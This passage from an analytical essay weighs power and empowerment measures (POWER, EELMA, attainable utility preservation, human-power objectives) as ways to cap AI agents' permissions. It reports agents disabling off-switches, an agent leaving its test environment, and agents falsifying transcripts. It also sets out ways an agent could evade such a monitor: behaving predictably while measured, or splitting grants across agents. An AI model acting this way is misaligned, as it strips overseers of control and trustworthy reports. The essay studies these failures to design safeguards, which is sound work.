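where the sum runs over every subset T of S, and |S| is the number of members of S. If the empty set has value 0, the dividend of a pair is v(1, 2) − v(1) − v(2), the same subtraction as before. For three permissions, one starts with the value of the triple, subtracts the values of the three pairs and adds back the values of the three single permissions. Adding up the dividends of all the subsets of a set gives back the value of that set.

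A pure conjunction has only one nonzero dividend. *Faith-Shap* (2022) describes the "unanimity game", in which a set is worth 1 if it contains every member of a particular group and 0 otherwise. If a set of permissions is dangerous exactly when it contains R, W and M, the dividend of {R, W, M} is 1 and every other set's is 0.

Suppose the company gives each of the office agent's 64 sets a value of 1 if it is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The dividends of {R, W, M} and {E, A, J} are then both 1. The full set of six contains both of these sets, so it has a dividend of −1 to correct for counting it twice. All other dividends are 0. Every minimal unsafe set has a dividend of 1 in such a game because all its smaller subsets have a value of 0. But the company must decide which outcomes to forbid before it can assign these values.

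Using empowerment as the value would avoid that decision, but it would take a lot of computation, because the number of dividends grows from 63 for six grants to more than a billion for 30. *A Characterized Softmax for Distributing Standing Across Multiple Affiliations* (2026) notes that interactions within the same game can be positive or negative. The total for a large set can therefore look normal when overlapping tools offset a dangerous pair, so the company would have to look at the individual dividends.

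The signal also fades quickly as harmless options multiply. Here is the two-switch example again, with more positions on each switch and still only one dangerous combination:

| Positions on each switch | Outcomes without and with publication | Rise in POWER | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 and 10 | 0.009 | 0.152 bits |
| 10 | 100 and 101 | 0.0001 | 0.014 bits |
| 100 | 10,000 and 10,001 | 0.00000001 | 0.00014 bits |

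Publishing the files does the same damage in the last row as in the first. An office agent that can write any text has far more than 10,000 harmless options, and any error in estimating its empowerment would probably be larger than the interaction.

### The answer depends on how one describes the states

Even the figure of 0.152 bits depends on a choice that the example made silently, which was to count publication as one new outcome. Other descriptions of the same tools give different answers:

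| How the description treats publication | Outcomes with both tools | POWER | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| It records only the two switches | 9 | 0.900 | 0 bits |
| It records whether the agent published the files | 10 | 0.909 | 0.152 bits |
| It also records which of nine files went out first | 18 | 0.947 | 1 bit |

The tools and the damage are the same in all three rows. A company whose logs show only that the agent "sent a message" would match the first row, because a leak and a routine reply would look identical.

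Klyubin and colleagues recognised this problem in 2005. They asked whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right. The same page is open afterwards, but the person can feel which hand moved. They chose to count whatever the agent itself can perceive. That makes sense for an animal learning to survive, but it's a poor rule for permissions, since an agent may never observe the harm it does to a customer. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes the choice of what to count explicit by adding a "sensor" that selects the relevant parts of the future state.

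Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses the same weakness to criticise arguments based on POWER. Turner and colleagues proved that, in many environments, most goals favour avoiding shutdown, partly because shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave. Thorstad replaces that state with "Dreamland", a large network of connected states that the agent also can't leave, where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, the same theorem implies that most goals favour going there.

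One could reply that a sensible agent would regard all the states in Dreamland as much the same. Thorstad is sympathetic to this reply but points out that it gives up the counting that the original argument relied on. Thorstad is criticizing a prediction about what AI agents will want. A company reviewing permissions doesn't need that prediction, but the objection still applies because the company would be counting states in the same way. An agent that can only write one of 1,000 notes on a private scratch pad has a POWER of 0.999 and almost 10 bits of empowerment. An agent with three options, one of which is to delete the customer database, has a POWER of 0.750 and 1.585 bits of empowerment.

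The company could treat the 1,000 notes as a single state, since nobody cares which one the agent writes. This correction is sensible, but it requires a judgement about which differences matter, and the measure was supposed to make such judgements unnecessary.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that the error can be arbitrarily large. In one example, a robot can give a person either of two interfaces. One is a board of seven switches unconnected to anything the person wants. At each of three steps the person can flip one switch or none, which gives 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. The other interface lets the person achieve any of four goals, but allows only 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would choose the board of switches.

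They also show that swapping which result belongs to which goal can leave an information measure unchanged, even if the person then never gets what they want. Empowerment has no term for goals, so a permission to switch on a green light gives an agent as much empowerment as a permission to publish the company's files, if the number of outcomes is the same. Their remedy is to measure how well the person could achieve each goal in a family of goals that somebody has to choose.

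### Choosing the goals

POWER averages over a distribution of goals. A company that wants to avoid listing harms might choose a distribution that expresses complete ignorance about those goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives three requirements for such a distribution. It must treat all outcomes alike, so that swapping the values a goal assigns to two outcomes produces an equally likely goal. It must not rule out any range of goals in advance. It must give zero probability to valuing every outcome equally, because an agent that did so would have no goal.

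Independent uniform rewards meet all three conditions. The first condition explains why POWER barely changes when publication becomes possible, because a distribution that treats all outcomes alike gives the company's worst disaster no more weight than any setting of the switches.

Having no reason to favor one outcome over another doesn't settle the ranking either, because two reward distributions can each treat all outcomes alike and still give opposite rankings. Suppose agent 1 can aim for any of three outcomes but ends up in a fourth 10% of the time, while agent 2 can reliably choose between two. With uniform rewards, agent 1 has the higher POWER, 0.725 against 0.667. But if each outcome independently has a 99% chance of being worth 1 and a 1% chance of being worth 0, agent 2 has the higher POWER, 0.9999 against 0.9990. Reliability matters more than variety when most outcomes are good.

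Tarsney proposes a more cautious definition, under which one position gives more power than another if it offers all the same possibilities and some extra ones, where a possibility is a probability distribution over final outcomes. This definition supports few conclusions about permissions. Under it, adding a grant never reduces an agent's power, since the agent can leave the grant unused. But it can't be used to compare two sets that each contain something the other lacks, such as {R, W, M}, which is unsafe, and {R, W, E}, which isn't. Comparing only the lists of grants gives a definite order for 665 of the 2,016 pairs of different sets. Tarsney also considers looser definitions, but concludes that without real information about an agent's goals, its options can't always be ranked by power.

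Turner and colleagues acknowledge that POWER depends on the distribution. If the only goal is to be shut down, the shutdown state has the maximum POWER. Their theorems are therefore about what holds for most rearrangements of a distribution, meaning most ways of reassigning the same rewards to different states. Thorstad objects that an agent pursues its own values, not rearrangements of them. A company reviewing permissions has a similar problem because it fears a few particular outcomes. Most rearrangements move the high reward from publishing the files to something harmless, so the company can learn little about the case it cares about from a result about most rearrangements.

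The company could instead give extra weight to harmful goals. Suppose that with probability w the agent's reward is 1 for publishing the files and 0 for everything else, and that otherwise its rewards are independent and uniform as before.

| Weight w on publishing the files | POWER if it can't publish | POWER if it can | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.909 | 0.009 |
| 0.1 | 0.810 | 0.918 | 0.108 |
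| 0.5 | 0.450 | 0.955 | 0.505 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Even a weight of 0.1 makes the difference about twelve times as large, and adding harmless options no longer hides it. But the company can assign this weight only if it has already thought of publication and judged it harmful. With w = 1, POWER measures almost the same thing as the closure algorithm, whether the agent can reach the forbidden outcome, but adds some information about speed. If the outcome is certain but takes k steps, POWER is γ^(k − 1), so with γ = 0.9 a leak that takes three calls scores 0.81. Weights can also express how serious each harm is, which a plain list of harms doesn't do.

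Empowerment leads to the same conclusion. If the sensor shows only whether the agent has published the files, each tool alone gives 0 bits of empowerment and the two together give 1 bit, so the interaction term identifies exactly the dangerous pair. But choosing that sensor amounts to listing publication as a forbidden outcome.

Between these extremes, the company could put weight on broad kinds of harm, such as outsiders having any of its confidential data. This would cover the payroll file even if the company had listed only customer records. Someone would still have to decide which states count as that kind of harm, and the categories can leave out some harms. If AISI had weighted only harms to its own systems in its July 2026 test, the score would not have counted what the agents did to strangers on the internet.

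## Using a power measure to set a limit

In the example with two switches, we could list every outcome the agent could reach. Nobody can do that for an agent that browses websites and writes free text, so a company that wanted to cap its agent's score would first have to estimate that score. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026) do this in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, using transcripts of what agents did.

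### Estimating empowerment from text

Their method, EELMA, measures how much an agent's choice of action reveals about what happens later. If s is the current state, a is the action the agent takes and s′ is a state it reaches a random number of steps later, the score is the average of

I(a; s′ | s),

the number of bits of information that a provides about s′ for someone who already knows s. EELMA estimates this in five steps:

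1. Collect triples from the transcripts: what the agent saw, what it did, and what it saw some steps later.
2. Use a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" come out close together.
3. Train a network to pick the true later observation from a batch that includes later observations from other runs, given only what the agent saw.
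4. Train it to do the same when it also knows what the agent did.
5. Subtract the first set of scores from the second and take the average.

If knowing the action doesn't make the true future easier to pick out, the result is close to zero. The calculation uses no goals or rewards.

In simple games, where Song and colleagues could also calculate the score directly, EELMA's estimates ranked states similarly to the direct calculation, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. But the estimates could depend heavily on how the observations were worded. When the researchers had a language model rephrase each observation in a disk-moving puzzle, EELMA's average estimate fell from 0.223 bits to 0.025, even though the agent's influence on the puzzle had not changed. The directly calculated value was 0.295 bits.

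### The login experiment

The result most relevant to permissions comes from WebArena, a benchmark of imitation websites. Song and colleagues switched off the automatic login on its site for managing a shop, so an agent had to find a username and password on another page and type them in. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, did this in 137 of 182 runs when it could remember one previous step.

Typing valid credentials scored an average of 0.268 bits, and typing invalid ones scored −0.094. True empowerment is never negative, but EELMA's approximation can be. The difference was clear for passwords but not statistically significant for usernames, possibly because a correct username gives no access without the right password. EELMA had not been given any information that logins were important, so the result is encouraging for detecting gains in access that nobody has listed in advance.

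EELMA is still some way from being a working alarm. The task required the agent to log in, so the experiment didn't test whether EELMA can detect access that an agent shouldn't have. Song and colleagues also compare averages, but a security team would need to know what share of valid logins a given threshold would catch and how many ordinary actions it would flag by mistake.

Two other tests show how the score can mislead. In a customer-service benchmark, three sizes of the open model Qwen2.5 ranked as expected on airline tasks: the smallest scored 0.59 bits, the middle one 0.71 and the largest 0.74. On retail tasks the order reversed. All three models failed at least 93% of these tasks, and the smaller ones invented many different invalid tool calls. Each invalid call produced a different error message, so the agent's action predicted what it would see next even though the action achieved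 nothing.

The other case involved WebArena's imitation of the discussion site Reddit. The largest of these Qwen models did badly on the tasks there, but its power score was about as high as those of models that did better. In 43 of its 106 runs, it had left the test environment for outside websites, including the real Reddit, and the variety of pages it visited raised its score.

Song and colleagues rightly treat both cases as failures of a capability measure. But a security team would want to know about an agent leaving its test environment, while a varied set of error messages is just noise to them. Both cases score high, so somebody has to read the transcripts to tell them apart.

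### What an agent does and what it could do

A more basic problem is that EELMA measures an agent's influence under its actual behaviour, which *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers et al., 2026) calls effective empowerment. A limit on grants requires potential empowerment, the original definition, which is the agent's maximum influence over all the ways it could behave.

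Suppose the office agent has R, W and M, and the company tracks only whether customer records have reached an outsider. In a certain situation, the agent either mails the records out or doesn't.

| How often the agent leaks in this situation | Effective empowerment | Potential empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Once in 1,000 times | 0.011 bits | 1 bit |
| Once in 100 times | 0.081 bits | 1 bit |
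| Half the time | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Always | 0 bits | 1 bit |

An agent that has a dangerous combination of permissions but doesn't use it scores 0, so a company that relied on this score would approve the combination. An agent that leaks at every opportunity also scores 0, because someone who knows the situation can already predict the leak and learns nothing from seeing the action.

Agents with the same permissions can also have very different scores. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, had the same access as GPT-4o in the login experiment but never logged in successfully in 182 runs. In a simple grid game, removing the instruction to reason step by step reduced an agent's score from 0.19 bits to 0.01, although it could still make the same moves. A weaker agent's score is therefore a poor basis for a limit, because its replacement might be able to do much more with the same permissions.

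Song and colleagues calculated the maximum only for small games. Two papers from October 2026 estimate it in larger settings, though not for language agents. Garg and colleagues use logged data from simulated robots. They train a set of behaviours, called skills, whose futures are as easy to tell apart as possible, and measure how well the future identifies the skill. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, also estimate empowerment from learned skills, then train an agent to seek states where it has many options. In Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, the agent learned to make tools and to build houses at night, when enemies appear.

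Both methods give only a lower bound on the maximum, because the training may miss behaviours that would give the agent more control. Even with exact calculations, they can therefore show that a set of grants exceeds a limit but not that it stays within one. With complete rules, the closure algorithm can err only by overestimating what the agent can do.

Garg and colleagues' training method penalises actions that differ from those in the data, so the estimates don't depend on guesses about untried behaviour. But if the data come from the company's logs, and no agent in those logs ever edited, approved and ran its own script, the estimate could easily miss RUN.

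### Penalising changes in what an agent could achieve

Instead of capping an agent's total power, a designer can make it costly for the agent to change its power while it works. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, call their version attainable utility preservation. The designer chooses some auxiliary goals, which can be random, and the agent receives

R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

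Here R is the reward for the task, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could earn under auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. The designer sets λ, the weight of the penalty.

Suppose an agent could earn 10, 8 and 12 under three auxiliary goals if it did nothing, and 10, 14 and 12 if it first obtained a new tool. The change is 6 and the total for doing nothing is 30. With λ = 0.67, the agent loses 0.67 × 6/30 = 0.134 for obtaining the tool. It would still obtain the tool for a task worth 1, but not for a convenience worth 0.1.

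The penalty covers gains as well as losses, because an agent that is about to be shut down could otherwise avoid shutdown without paying for it. Turner and colleagues tested this and other design choices in five small grid worlds. The full version looks nine steps ahead and compares each action with doing nothing from that point on. It behaved well in all five, but each of these changes caused a failure:

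| Change to the method | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| Compare with the starting state | Stopped a moving pallet that it should have left alone |
| Compare with a world in which it had never acted | Rescued a vase for the reward, then put it back where it would break |
| Penalise only losses of ability | Disabled its off-switch |
| Look only one step ahead | Disabled its off-switch |

The last failure is especially relevant to chaining. When shutdown is two steps away, disabling the switch now looks almost the same one step later as doing nothing, because an agent that did nothing could still disable the switch then. In the paper's illustration, the penalty is 1 when it should be 1/(1 − γ), or 250 with the γ of 0.996 used in the experiments. The penalty for editing a script that will run next week could be too small for the same reason.

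*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied the method to SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which an agent can damage patterns of living cells. The method used a single auxiliary goal, which a program had generated from random exploration. The table compares the results with those of an agent trained the same way but without the penalty.

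| Task | Side effects compared with the ordinary agent | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, simple version | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more cells to damage | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns, with cells appearing at random | 39% | Higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |

These are good results for a method that receives no description of the damage it should avoid, but they depend on λ, and at high values the agent stopped moving. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) raises the weight of a similar penalty after each violation and lowers it after safe actions, so that the long-run violation rate stays within a chosen target. This approach suits small, frequent violations better than a leak of customer records, which the company needs to prevent the first time.

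A company also can't use this penalty to decide whether a set of grants is too large. If the company gives the office agent all six grants on the first day, the agent would still have all six after doing nothing, so the penalty for having them is zero. The penalty might still discourage the agent from obtaining a seventh.

### Protecting people's power

Another approach is to measure how much power people have and give the AI system the objective of preserving or increasing it. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) tested a robot with this objective in a small grid world. A locked door blocked a person's way, and the robot didn't know where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

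Their measure of one person's power is

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ,

where C(g) is the probability that the person achieves goal g, and the sum covers all the goals the person might have. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so reliable options count for more. With ζ = 2, a free choice between two certain outcomes gives log₂ 2 = 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, gives log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

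Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive this formula from axioms, with a version of C that also discounts for delay. One axiom is neutrality, which means that the measure depends on how achievable the goals are and not on what they are. Another requires the power a person has in two unconnected situations to add up, which leads to the logarithm. To combine the power of several people, they use

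P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

where the sum is over people. The axioms behind this formula include treating everyone alike and favouring transfers of power from stronger people to weaker ones. A larger ξ gives more protection to the people with the least power. A further formula combines P over time and across uncertain futures.

The choice of ξ matters more than it may seem. The 2025 paper sets it to 1, so that no gain to one other person can justify taking away someone's last bit of choice. But gains to two other people can:

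| People's power before, in bits | P before | Power after, in bits | P after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 10 | −0.001 |
| 1, 1, 1 | −0.585 | 0, 10, 10 | −0.003 |

The robot would avoid the change in the first row, where P falls, and favour the change in the second, where P rises. According to a result in the 2026 paper, the protection holds against gains to at most 2^ξ − 1 other people who start with 1 bit each. Protecting one customer against the interests of 1,000 others would therefore take a ξ of about 10.

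An assistant whose objective ignores other people can harm them. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) reports 106 layouts of a simulated environment in which an assistant that maximised one user's empowerment reduced a bystander's empowerment. Maximising the sum of both people's empowerment raised the bystander's in 52% of those layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. It also reduced the user's reward.

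Heitzig and Potham acknowledge several possible side effects of their objective. A robot that considers itself very helpful may disable its pause button, and it will usually disable a button that destroys it, because people would permanently lose its help. It may give people false beliefs about each other if that helps them coordinate. It may also gain more power than the people it serves, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand. The 2026 paper analyses simple situations mathematically and leaves empirical tests to a companion paper. Both papers call for independent attempts to find faults in the approach.

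A company could use the measure as a limit by forbidding actions that push people's long-term power below its starting level. The 2026 paper mentions this possibility but includes the caveat that every course of action might violate the limit. The company would also need a model of how a leak affects what its customers can do. Since the measure treats everyone alike, any new options an attacker gains from stolen records would count as an increase in people's power, unless the company excluded attackers.

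### What a usable limit would need

As with the two switches, the company first has to decide which facts the score covers. Ji and colleagues had to make this choice even in a game, where they measured empowerment over what the agent was carrying. They left out its health and hunger because full control over health would include the ability to lower it. For the office agent, the score should at least cover who has the customer records and whose code has run under the job's account. It should also cover other people's systems.

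The limit also needs a fixed baseline, such as the last set of grants that somebody reviewed as a whole. If the company instead compares each request with the agent's current grants, a series of small increases can pass one at a time, which is how the office agent got all six grants. Even with a fixed baseline, the score doesn't show which grant to refuse, because the amount each grant adds can depend on the order in which they are made. If the description records only whether LEAK has happened and M is granted last, R and W add nothing and M adds a full bit. If W were granted last, W would add the full bit instead.

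Choosing a threshold is harder, because bits don't measure damage. Song and colleagues found that GPT-4o averaged 0.688 bits on WebArena's shopping site, where it acted as a customer, and 0.455 on its shop administration site. GPT-4o-mini and o3 also scored higher as customers. A limit of 0.5 bits would have blocked GPT-4o as a customer but allowed it as an administrator, although an administrator can usually do far more harm.

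To connect the score to harm, a company could give agents many different sets of grants in a sealed copy of its systems, have testers try to cause damage, and check whether the sets that allowed serious damage scored higher. None of the studies described here has done this. The estimate would also have to be precise enough to set a limit. When Song and colleagues trained EELMA three times on o3's shopping transcripts, the estimates were 0.600, 0.578 and 0.481 bits. The spread of 0.119 bits is more than eight times the signal from the dangerous combination in the two-switch example with ten positions per switch.

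Finally, the limit has to be hard to get around. An agent could lower its EELMA score by behaving predictably during the measurement, or by falsifying the transcripts, as some agents did in the Hugging Face case. A team could divide one agent's grants between two agents that share a folder, to keep each under the limit. A score for the maximum, calculated for connected agents together from permission records that agents can't edit, would resist all three tactics, but it would still depend on the company's rules.

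### Ranking agents and flagging jumps

The evidence supports more modest uses. On three of the four WebArena sites, four models' EELMA scores correlated with their task rewards at 0.83 to 0.94, but across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39. A company can therefore reasonably use the scores to compare two versions of its agent on the same tasks with the same grants, provided both are competent at the work. If the new version scores much higher, the company has a reason to repeat its security tests before deploying it, though a lower score would not justify skipping them.

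A company could also have a person review any action with an unusually high score. The login result makes this worth trying, first in a test environment where the company can count false alarms. It would work best for kinds of access that appear in earlier transcripts, because EELMA learns what usually follows an action from those transcripts.

Flagged actions could also help the company find rules missing from its list. If the agent used its shell, grant S, to open a log file containing the job's password, a high score could lead a reviewer to the missing rule that S gives RUN. The company would still base its decision to withdraw S on that rule.
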